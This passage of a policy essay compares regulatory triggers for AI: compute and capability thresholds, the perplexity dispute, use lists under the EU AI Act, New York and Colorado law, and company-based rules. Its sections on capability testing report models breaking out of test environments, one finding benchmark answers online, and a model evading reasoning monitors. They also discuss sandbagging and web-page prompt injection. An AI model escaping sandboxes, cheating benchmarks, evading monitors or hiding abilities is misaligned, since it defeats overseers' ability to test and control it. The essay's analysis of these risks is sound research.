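California can penalise a large frontier developer under SB 53 for breaking commitments in its own framework, but the developer chooses the capability threshold. In the EU, test results are only one of the Annex XIII criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk.

A legislature that wanted companies to know whether the duties applied to them would have to define the score more exactly. Suppose the duties began at a score of 60% on a test with 50 practice networks. A model whose true success rate was exactly 60% would often score between 53% and 67% by chance, so its developer could repeat the test until the model scored below the threshold. With 500 networks, the usual range would shrink to about 58% to 62%. The legislature would also have to specify how many runs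 count.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot changed a model in a way that a capability test can detect but a compute threshold cannot. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download, so it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

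The two versions probably took almost the same amount of computation, because removing one subject from the training data shortens training very little. Under a compute threshold, a developer therefore gains nothing by removing it. Under a capability threshold of 85% on Moonshot's test, the developer would have benefited, because the released version would have triggered no duties. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7% according to Moonshot, would have triggered them.

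The released model, which scored 81%, may still be dangerous. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored only 33.3%, so the released model is much better at hacking even after the cuts. To choose between a threshold of 50% and one of 85%, a legislature would have to know what a model with each score could do to a real company, and it can't learn that from the score alone.

Moonshot has also published the weights, so it cannot recall the model, and people who download it can train it on the missing material. A regulator could ask the developer of an open model to train a copy on such material before release and test that copy as well.

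### Late results and missed abilities

A developer can test a model only once it exists, so a capability threshold cannot trigger duties before training. Developers can reduce the delay by testing partly trained versions. A law can also require early precautions at a compute threshold, as Heim and Koessler proposed.

Some precautions have to be in place before testing starts. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability with the safeguards off. A duty to contain dangerous models would have come too late if it had applied only after OpenAI had the results.

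Testers can also miss an ability that better prompts or software would reveal. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, one model's score rose from 70.3% to 100% when only its setup changed. Testers can try several scaffolds and give the model some extra training on the task. They also need a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, because refusals show little about its ability.

A legislature can allow for capabilities that testers miss by setting the threshold lower. If better scaffolds typically raised scores by 20 points in the year after release, a legislature worried about models that score 60% could start the duties at 40%. Because later gains are uncertain, the lower threshold would also impose the duties on developers of some models that never reach 60%.

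### Models that recognise a test

A test is less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The OpenAI system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects awareness of testing to increase further.

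A model's ability to recognise tests is less of a problem for a threshold based on hacking ability than for one based on a tendency to deceive. If a model knows it is being tested and obeys an order to stay inside its test environment, that proves little about what it would do elsewhere. But when the test measures whether the model can break into a network, awareness spoils the result only if the model holds back.

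A model that holds back would still be hard to detect, because one that could score 70% but deliberately scores 40% looks like any other model that scores 40%. Testers can make the test harder to recognise by building tasks from records of real work. They can also give the model extra training that rewards it for solving such tasks, which makes it harder for the model to hide an ability. After release, they can compare its scores with what users achieve. These methods make a false low score less likely, but none can rule one out.

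Cheating can make a score too high instead. Constantin also reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online. A regulator who accepted that score would have overestimated the skill the benchmark measures, though the escape itself would have been worth investigating.

### Who runs the test, and how long it lasts

Developers often run the tests that determine their own duties. Fixing the threshold in advance stops a developer from deciding afterwards that whatever result it got is acceptable. But the developer can still influence the result by choosing the tasks, the scaffold and the number of attempts. For example, a developer that tests a model only with a weak scaffold can get a low score and report it honestly.

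Outside testers are the obvious remedy if they get enough access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. In October 2026 the company gave six people from the research organisation METR employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This arrangement depends on the company's consent and would be impractical for a start-up with ten employees. A law could instead let an approved laboratory test small developers' models for a fixed fee.

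Even an honestly run test stops being useful once most models pass it. According to an Anthropic text that 53AI reposted, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on a benchmark that asks them to reproduce research results, and fifteen months later they had saturated it. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, estimated at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, close to the limit of what its existing tasks could measure.

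Regulators can replace old tests more easily if they put old and new ones on a common scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a method that Anthropic has used, which estimates both the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark from many results. In the simplest version of this kind of method, the chance that a model of ability a solves a task of difficulty d is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

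Two hypothetical models with abilities of 3 and 4 would score 95% and 98% on an old test of difficulty 0, so the test barely separates them. On a new test of difficulty 4, they would score 27% and 50%. A legislature could set its threshold at an ability of 3.5, and the regulator could switch from the old test to the new one without changing the threshold.

The common scale works best when all the tests measure the same ability. Moonshot's cuts would hardly affect an index that combined hacking with mathematics, translation and dozens of other subjects. For a law about hacking, the regulator would need an index made only of hacking tests.

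### Perplexity as a single yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly over whether one number could serve as a limit for the whole industry. On November 22, Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies' models be compared by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He wanted developers to agree not to exceed limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they could better understand and monitor AI. Eight days later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

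A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

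OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on a body of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know which ones.

That uncertainty is part of the case for perplexity. A hacking test can reveal only hacking ability, while a fall in perplexity might give regulators a sign of an ability that nobody has thought to test. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of operations leaves out. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

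Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. First, it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It therefore leaves out anything the model gains from later reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal capability score, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica report:

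| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Roughly the same | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Another example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Kimi's technical blog describes as K3 with much more post-training computation. The two models share the same pretraining, so a perplexity limit would have missed the rise in the hacking score from 33.3% to 81%.

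Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily game the measure by adjusting its training to make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker. Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If a second company's model gives the text in the example above the same total probability of 1/64 but splits it into six tokens, its perplexity is 2 instead of 4. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to a fixed limit than OpenAI's because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Companies could correct for this by averaging over characters, but they would also have to measure their models on the same text, and OpenAI used private code as its test text.

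Third, limiting only pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Even a well-chosen limit might give little warning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate but a little over five months at the later one. Two combined capability scores do not show the same acceleration. METR tentatively attributes this gap to differences in how well models use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's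 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Regulators' view of progress in 2026 would therefore depend on whether they relied on log-perplexity or the combined scores.

The two companies' positions are closer than they appear in the dispute. Pachocki wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan would keep loss but add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Kaplan's evidence is convincing against a limit based on perplexity alone. It also shows that perplexity is more like training compute than a hacking test, because it is a proxy for general ability, not tied to a particular harm. Anthropic's overall capability score has the same limitation, and outsiders cannot recalculate it.

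### When a capability threshold becomes a label

Capability could also replace compute in the legal definition of a frontier model. In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* urged Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, define the frontier by abilities relevant to the risks behind the law. The body would consult companies and update the definition regularly. One reason the article gives is that a compute threshold designed for a handful of models will soon cover many more. It cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Another reason is that developers can distil or compress large models into small ones that fall outside the law.

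The Center for Data Innovation wants the definition to follow dangerous abilities but also wants the category to stay relatively small, and these aims can conflict. If 200 models could each help someone attack a power grid, a definition based on danger would cover all 200, not just the best few that a definition based on the frontier would cover. The Center praises the EU's relative test of high-impact capabilities, but that test can stop covering a dangerous model once better ones appear. A fixed level of ability makes more sense for a law about catastrophes, and the agency should lower its demands only when society has become better defended.

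An agency would eventually have to turn its definition into tests. Suppose it decided that a frontier model is one that scores at least 60% on a particular hacking benchmark. That definition would work much like a category label, because officials would apply the cutoff instead of asking what the model can do. Developers could train a model that is good at hacking to score badly on the benchmark, and a dangerous model that scored 59% would trigger no duties. The score would still be more directly related to the harm than training compute is.

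The agency can avoid this by defining the ability in words, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, and treating the benchmark as evidence. If a model scored above 60%, the agency would presume that it has the ability, and the developer could rebut that presumption. If the model scored lower, the agency could still impose duties by showing that it had broken into such a network outside the benchmark. The EU's 10^25 threshold already works as a presumption, and the EU can also designate models below it. Companies would lose some certainty, as Kaplow's account of standards predicts, but a developer whose model scored far from 60% would rarely face a dispute.

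### The first three test systems

A capability threshold works better for the large harmless model than a compute threshold does. Testers found no dangerous abilities in it, so its developer would have no duties beyond the testing itself. The developer might have to repeat the tests when better scaffolds appeared.

The efficient dangerous model would exceed a capability threshold for hacking despite its low training compute. But a model's score is unknown until someone tests it, so a capability threshold cannot determine which developers must run the tests. If the law required tests only for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, this model would go untested and again be exempt from oversight.

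A cheap screening test for every general-purpose model would reduce the number that need the full tests. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and the screening test flags 9 of those 10 along with 5% of the harmless ones. About 59 models would need the full tests. Developers of the other 941 would pay only for the screening, though one of those models would be dangerous.

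A capability threshold would cover the assembled system only if the law applied the test to the finished product, including its tools and scaffold. The score can also change after release, without further training, if the company replaces one of the models or rewrites the scaffold. The company would have to repeat the screening test after each substantial change, and run the full tests if the screening test flagged the new version.

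## Duties triggered by use

The hiring score is a short formula that can only do arithmetic. Its danger comes from an employer using it to decide who gets an interview, and a regulator could not assess that danger with a hacking test. Legislators can instead make use the trigger by listing the uses that worry them. The duties then apply to any product intended for a listed use, however small the model inside it.

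### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act has two routes to high-risk status, which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces in full. The first covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as lifts and toys. The second covers AI systems intended for a use listed in Annex III, which has eight areas:

- biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces at a distance
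- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including public benefits, credit, and life and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers have lighter duties, such as assigning competent staff to oversee the system and telling people about its use, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that classification depends on the system's intended use. The provider sets that use in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

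Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* arranges the classification as a series of questions. For the hiring score, the answers are:

1. Is it an AI system? Yes, because someone derived the formula from a firm's past records.
2. Does the Act ban the use? No.
3. Is it part of a regulated product, such as a lift? No.
4. Does Annex III list the use? Yes. The employment entry names systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates.
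5. Does an exemption apply? No, because the score profiles people.

The exemption is in Article 6(3). It removes a listed system from the high-risk class if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
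- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment

A program that copies job titles and dates from CVs into a table could qualify, since the law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The hiring score cannot qualify, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Under EU privacy law, profiling includes using personal data to predict how someone will perform at work.

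The seller could not call the score preparatory either. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the Commission takes the view that a tool producing a specific recommendation or evaluation is not preparatory, according to another law firm, Cuatrecasas. The tool would also stay high-risk if a recruiter made the final choice, because under the draft, as Data Protection Report notes, a person's role in the decision does not change what a listed tool is for.

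The Act required the Commission to publish these guidelines by February 2, 2026. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, noted that they were still in draft in late July. The final version will not be binding, but Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, expects national authorities to follow it.

### Companies that classify their own products

The provider decides whether its product meets the conditions in Article 6(3). It must write down its assessment before it sells the product, and it must register the product in an EU database. A national authority can ask to see the assessment, but no one has to approve it in advance.

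The Commission wanted the Digital Omnibus to abolish registration for these products. Parliament and the member states refused, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the register but removes from the form the short summary of why the provider considers the product exempt and the list of countries where it is available. The provider still has to name the condition it relies on, so a journalist could find out from the register that a company had called its recruiting tool "preparatory", but not the company's reasons.

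The register also lists only companies that accept that Annex III describes their product. A company that decides its tool is not an AI system, or is not meant for a listed use, has nothing to register, so outsiders cannot distinguish it from a company that never considered the question.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

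Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to new copies of the same model. If one company launches a hiring score in November 2027 and a competitor launches an identical one a month later, the first company could sell its score for years without the high-risk duties its competitor would have. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed.

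### Uses as labels

A list of uses, such as Annex III of the EU AI Act, is also a set of category labels. An inspector applying it checks whether a product belongs to a named class, such as tools for evaluating job candidates, not whether that particular tool harms anyone. The same duties therefore apply to an accurate and fair hiring tool as to a biased one.

The list also omits car insurance, though it includes life and health insurance, so a pricing formula that makes driving unaffordable in certain postcodes is not classed as high-risk. The draft guidelines, as quoted by the compliance company Modulos, describe Annex III as "an exhaustive list". The Commission can add a use if it falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. Adding a use outside those areas would require new legislation.

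Still, these labels are more closely related to harm than a count of operations is. A regulator who knows that a tool is used for recruitment can infer who might be hurt and how, and can choose a relevant check, such as comparing how often the tool rejects men and women. Knowing that a model took 10^25 FLOP to train doesn't help with any of this.

### "Substantially assist or replace"

Many tools play only a small part in a decision, so a law based on use has to specify how large that part must be. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce on July 5, 2023, applies to hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. It covers only tools that are built with machine learning, statistical modelling or a similar technique and that produce a simple output such as a score. An employer that uses one must commission an independent audit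 for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants.

The city's rules count a tool as substantially assisting or replacing discretion in three situations:

1. The employer relies on the output alone.
2. The employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

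Suppose an employer gives the hiring score 28% of the weight and gives 24% each to an interview, a work sample and references. The law covers the score because it outweighs every other criterion. If a second employer gives the same score 45% and an interview 55%, the law does not cover it, even though the score has far more influence on who gets the job than it does at the first employer. Equal weights of 50% would also fall outside the law. Only the employer knows the weights, and it can change them without modifying the software.

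### The search for New York's audits

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, tested how much of this an applicant could see. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students checked 391 employers, most of which had hired recent Cornell graduates, for the documents that the law requires. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its profiles on two job sites. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

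Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with nothing on its website might:

- not use such a tool
- not know about the law
- have decided that its tool is outside the law
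- be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be withholding it
- send its notices by email or post
- have put the documents where nobody could find them

Some of these are breaches and others are legal, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. All 23 may have been right, but nobody outside the companies could check.

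The published audits may also make hiring tools look fairer than they are. They report impact ratios. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so if a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market fall below that level. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

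An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to keep it private. A discrimination lawsuit that relied on the published audit could cost more than the city's maximum penalty of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

The city's own checks were not much better at finding breaches. In December 2025, after an audit, New York's State Comptroller called the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the auditors found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a press release reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

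The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department committed to most of them. Better enforcement would uncover more employers that ignore the law, but it would not help with an employer that really does give its score 45% of the weight.

Some employers responded to the law by no longer using AI hiring tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It is unknown whether applicants benefited, because the recruiters who replaced the tools may be just as biased and do not have to publish audits.

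Wright and colleagues recommend basing coverage on the system's purpose. The law would then apply to any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer claims to use it or how it was built. The EU takes roughly this approach, but a tool must first count as an AI system, which depends on how it was built.

### Colorado's change of trigger

Colorado removed most of that technical test in 2026. Its 2024 AI Act would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems used in important decisions about people, and it defined an AI system, much as the EU does, as one that infers how to generate outputs. The act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, so the 2024 act will never take effect, as the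 law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes.

The replacement is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. Its trigger is "automated decision-making technology", defined as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. The definition doesn't require learning or inference. The duties apply when the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or public benefits. The bill would cover Lender B's handwritten credit score, which the EU's definition excludes.

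A tool materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. This threshold is much lower than New York's. The four laws below differ in how they treat a hiring score that counts for 45% of a decision when an interview counts for the other 55%.

| Law | Required link between tool and decision | Is the score covered? |
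|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Substantially assists or replaces discretion | No, because the interview counts for more |
| California's privacy regulations | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | No, if the recruiter understands the score, considers other information and can overrule it |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Materially influences the decision | Yes |
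| EU AI Act | Intended for evaluating candidates | Yes, at any weight |

Colorado's new law has a wider trigger but imposes fewer duties. It no longer requires impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Companies must still tell people that they use the technology. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the tool's role in it. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review, which the company must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

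The exclusions reintroduce some category labels. They exempt calculators, spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning, and activities relating to fraud prevention. The fraud prevention exemption could matter a great deal. Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud using its MiDAS software, and a company running similar software in Colorado could argue that its work was fraud prevention.

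### The case for looking at use

The same software can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. An employer might use the hiring score to suggest training courses to its staff, and a bad suggestion would waste an afternoon. If the employer uses the same formula to reject applicants, a mistake can keep someone from getting a job. Testing the formula alone could not distinguish these cases, since the arithmetic is identical.

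Use-based duties also apply to small models. A model that scores job applicants may take almost no computation to build and have no dangerous abilities, so compute and capability thresholds would not cover it. EU law still classes it as high-risk solely because it is used in hiring.

Duties triggered by use also let a company prepare early. The company knows what it intends to sell before it starts building, so it can collect suitable data and keep records from the beginning, which a developer that has to wait for test results cannot do.

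Systems built from several models also cause less trouble when duties depend on use. If a firm sold such a system for screening job applicants, a regulator would not have to decide which of its models mattered. Freshfields reports that the Commission's draft treats coordinated AI agents as high-risk when they serve a high-risk purpose together, and excludes only separable components that do procedural or preparatory work.

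### Models without a declared use

These advantages depend on someone declaring a use, and the provider of a general-purpose model may have no specific use to declare. Suppose a recruiter asks an ordinary chatbot to rank 200 CVs, although its provider never offered it for recruitment. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that gives an existing system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, so the employer would have to document the workings of a model it cannot inspect.

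Colorado's law reaches a similar result in a different way. Its definition excludes a general chatbot if nobody intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids them. The recruiter intends such a use, so the employer would probably have duties, but the chatbot's developer would not because it did not market the product for that purpose. Both laws place responsibility on the party that knows how the chatbot is used but may know very little about the model.

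Criminals will not declare their uses. A gang that hires people to write software for attacking hospitals will not register that use, even if it is on a list of high-risk uses, and hacking is already a crime. A duty on the model's supplier might help, but the supplier can truthfully state that it intended the model for something else.

The EU partly addressed this problem when it banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. Since December 2, 2026, the ban has covered systems intended for that purpose. It also covers systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose providers lack adequate safeguards. A provider cannot avoid the ban by declaring an innocent purpose, so it has to find out what its system can do.

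A similar rule for hacking would be harder to write because security teams have good reasons to want a model that breaks into their own networks, whereas there is no legitimate demand for fake nude images of people who have not agreed to them. The rule would have to distinguish adequate safeguards from ones that also stop security teams. It would in effect be a capability trigger, since the provider's duties would depend on whether the model could reliably carry out an attack.

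Harm can also happen before anyone outside the company uses a model. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during OpenAI's own test, so there was no customer whose purpose a regulator could examine. Legislators could list testing for dangerous abilities as a use and require secure test environments. They would also have to list other internal uses, such as letting an unreleased model write a company's software, and an accident during training would still be hard to describe as a use.

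Defenders of use-based duties can reply that they never meant these duties to catch dangerous models. Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a European Parliament briefing, describes the Act as regulating systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The two sets of rules protect different people. A bias audit can protect job applicants, but it won't show whether a model can attack a power grid. This is a good reason to have both kinds of rule, and it greatly weakens the complaint that use-based duties miss dangerous models. Some dangerous products may still fall under neither.

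### The benefits rule program and the efficient dangerous model

Annex III lists the use of AI by public authorities to decide who is eligible for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. The benefits rule program makes these decisions for 100,000 claims. But the first test in the EU's classification is whether a system is an AI system, and this program is not, so an inspector never considers its use.

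In Colorado, the program meets the definition of automated decision-making technology, and public benefits are on the list. The law's duties apply to "a person doing business in Colorado", which plainly includes a private contractor that runs the program but may not include a state agency.

Even if the law applied, it might not expose the error. A claimant whose income the program counts twice has no data to correct, because the income on file is accurate and the mistake is in the program's rule. Human review would help only if the claimant noticed the shortfall and asked for a review, as under the GDPR. An impact assessment done beforehand might have caught the error. Colorado's 2024 act required such assessments, but only for AI systems, so it probably would not have covered this program.

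Duties triggered by use cover the efficient dangerous model less well. Its provider might sell it as a tool for finding weaknesses in a customer's own network, a lawful purpose that Annex III does not list. The annex's entry on critical infrastructure covers components that protect the physical safety of power and water supplies, and Cuatrecasas reports that the draft guidelines exclude systems meant only for cybersecurity. Colorado's law would not apply either, because breaking into a computer is not a decision about a person's job, loan or benefits.

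If an electricity company built the model into its grid-control software, that software could become high-risk, and the software's provider would have to manage the risks of that use. Anyone who used the model to attack the same grid from outside would have no duties under the list.

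## Duties triggered by who the developer is

A legislature can attach duties to the developer itself, based on its revenue, its research budget or its name. The duties can then apply to whatever that developer builds. One reason to do this is that a company's spending on AI is harder to change than its product's declared use, which the company can change by rewriting the instructions.

### The argument for regulating companies

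The fullest case for this approach comes from Dean Ball, the analyst who called compute thresholds ineffective, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue as follows:

1. Training compute is a poor proxy for danger, and nobody has found a better technical one.
2. Researchers disagree about how to recognise dangerous abilities, so a law should not depend on them to decide whom it covers.
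3. Some risks come from how a company operates and not from any single model.
4. Duties based on use fall on people who cannot detect or repair dangers that arise during training.
5. The companies at the frontier are few and change slowly, so a law can identify them by their spending.

They conclude that a law on frontier AI should mainly use company characteristics as its trigger. They limit this conclusion to new and severe risks, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and systems that deceive their developers. Their proposal does not cover narrow software, such as a program that processes insurance claims, nor does it cover the benefits rule program or the hiring score.

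Their main evidence against using compute as a trigger is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations. They also expect compute to become harder to count. If a model above the threshold discovered a more efficient design, and its developer used it to train a second model below the threshold, legislators would have to decide whether to count the second model as a frontier model because of where its design came from.

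A trigger based on dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for them. If developers didn't look, the rules would miss some of the models they were meant to cover, and governments would lose information about AI risks, much of which comes from these developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities, if legislators wrote it cautiously.

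They give two examples of risks that come from the company. In the first, a developer guards a valuable training method badly, and a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful models. In the second, a company has a capable agent that knows nothing secret about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does have such knowledge. Separate tests might clear both models, but the company could create a serious danger by letting them work together.

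One argument for regulating AI developers rests on a comparison with banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, partly because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. The bank comparison fits a company that runs its models on its own computers and keeps changing them. It fits open models less well, because nothing that goes wrong inside the developer can alter copies already downloaded.

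### What a covered company has to answer for

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute covering any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration and suggest that a legislature could instead count only spending on compute.

Once a company meets this condition, its duties can apply to all of its work on advanced AI. A law that regulates models has to define what counts as a new model, because each one requires a new disclosure. This is difficult when developers keep retraining, combining and scaffolding the models they already have. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found in the models and systems it is training, storing or deploying. The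 company might also have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase their abilities or the risk of severe harm.

If a covered company joined six small models with a scaffold, its next report would have to include any major new ability of the combined system. It would also have to include any major new ability of a model that only the company's staff used, such as the unreleased one that helped attack Hugging Face. But the trigger does not determine how demanding the duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention possibilities from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face, without choosing between them.

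The sample wording still relies partly on a category label. Spending counts toward the threshold only if it goes to developing or training models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning comparable to a typical person's. Suppose a company spends $700 million on such models and $500 million on software for warehouse robots. Only $700 million of its $1.2 billion counts. If engineers work on both projects, the company has to divide their salaries between the two, and it may be able to choose a division that keeps it below the threshold.

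### Four kinds of company

The first example is a small firm that has built the efficient dangerous model. At 2024 prices, the chips for the model's training run cost about $3.5 million. If the firm spends $20 million a year on AI, it has no duties because its spending is only 2% of the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply to this objection that the companies with the most advanced systems will still create distinctive risks, so a rule for those companies will be necessary even if it is not enough. If only a manageable number of smaller firms could build some dangerous kind of system, legislators could write a second company-based rule for them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on owning or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close international cooperation. They would put more money into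 protecting critical infrastructure, but concede that they "do not have any very good answer" to how the law should treat dangerous systems behind the frontier.

The opposite case is a company that spends $2 billion a year on general-purpose models and has found no dangerous abilities in any of them. The sample wording covers this company as long as it keeps spending, whereas a capability threshold would require little of it beyond repeating the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan would answer that a widely used system can do great harm without being able to build a weapon. For example, an attacker could hide instructions on web pages to trick the system's agents into revealing private data. A large company can also absorb the cost more easily. Duties that cost $10 million a year would take 0.5% of this company's AI budget, but half of the small firm's.

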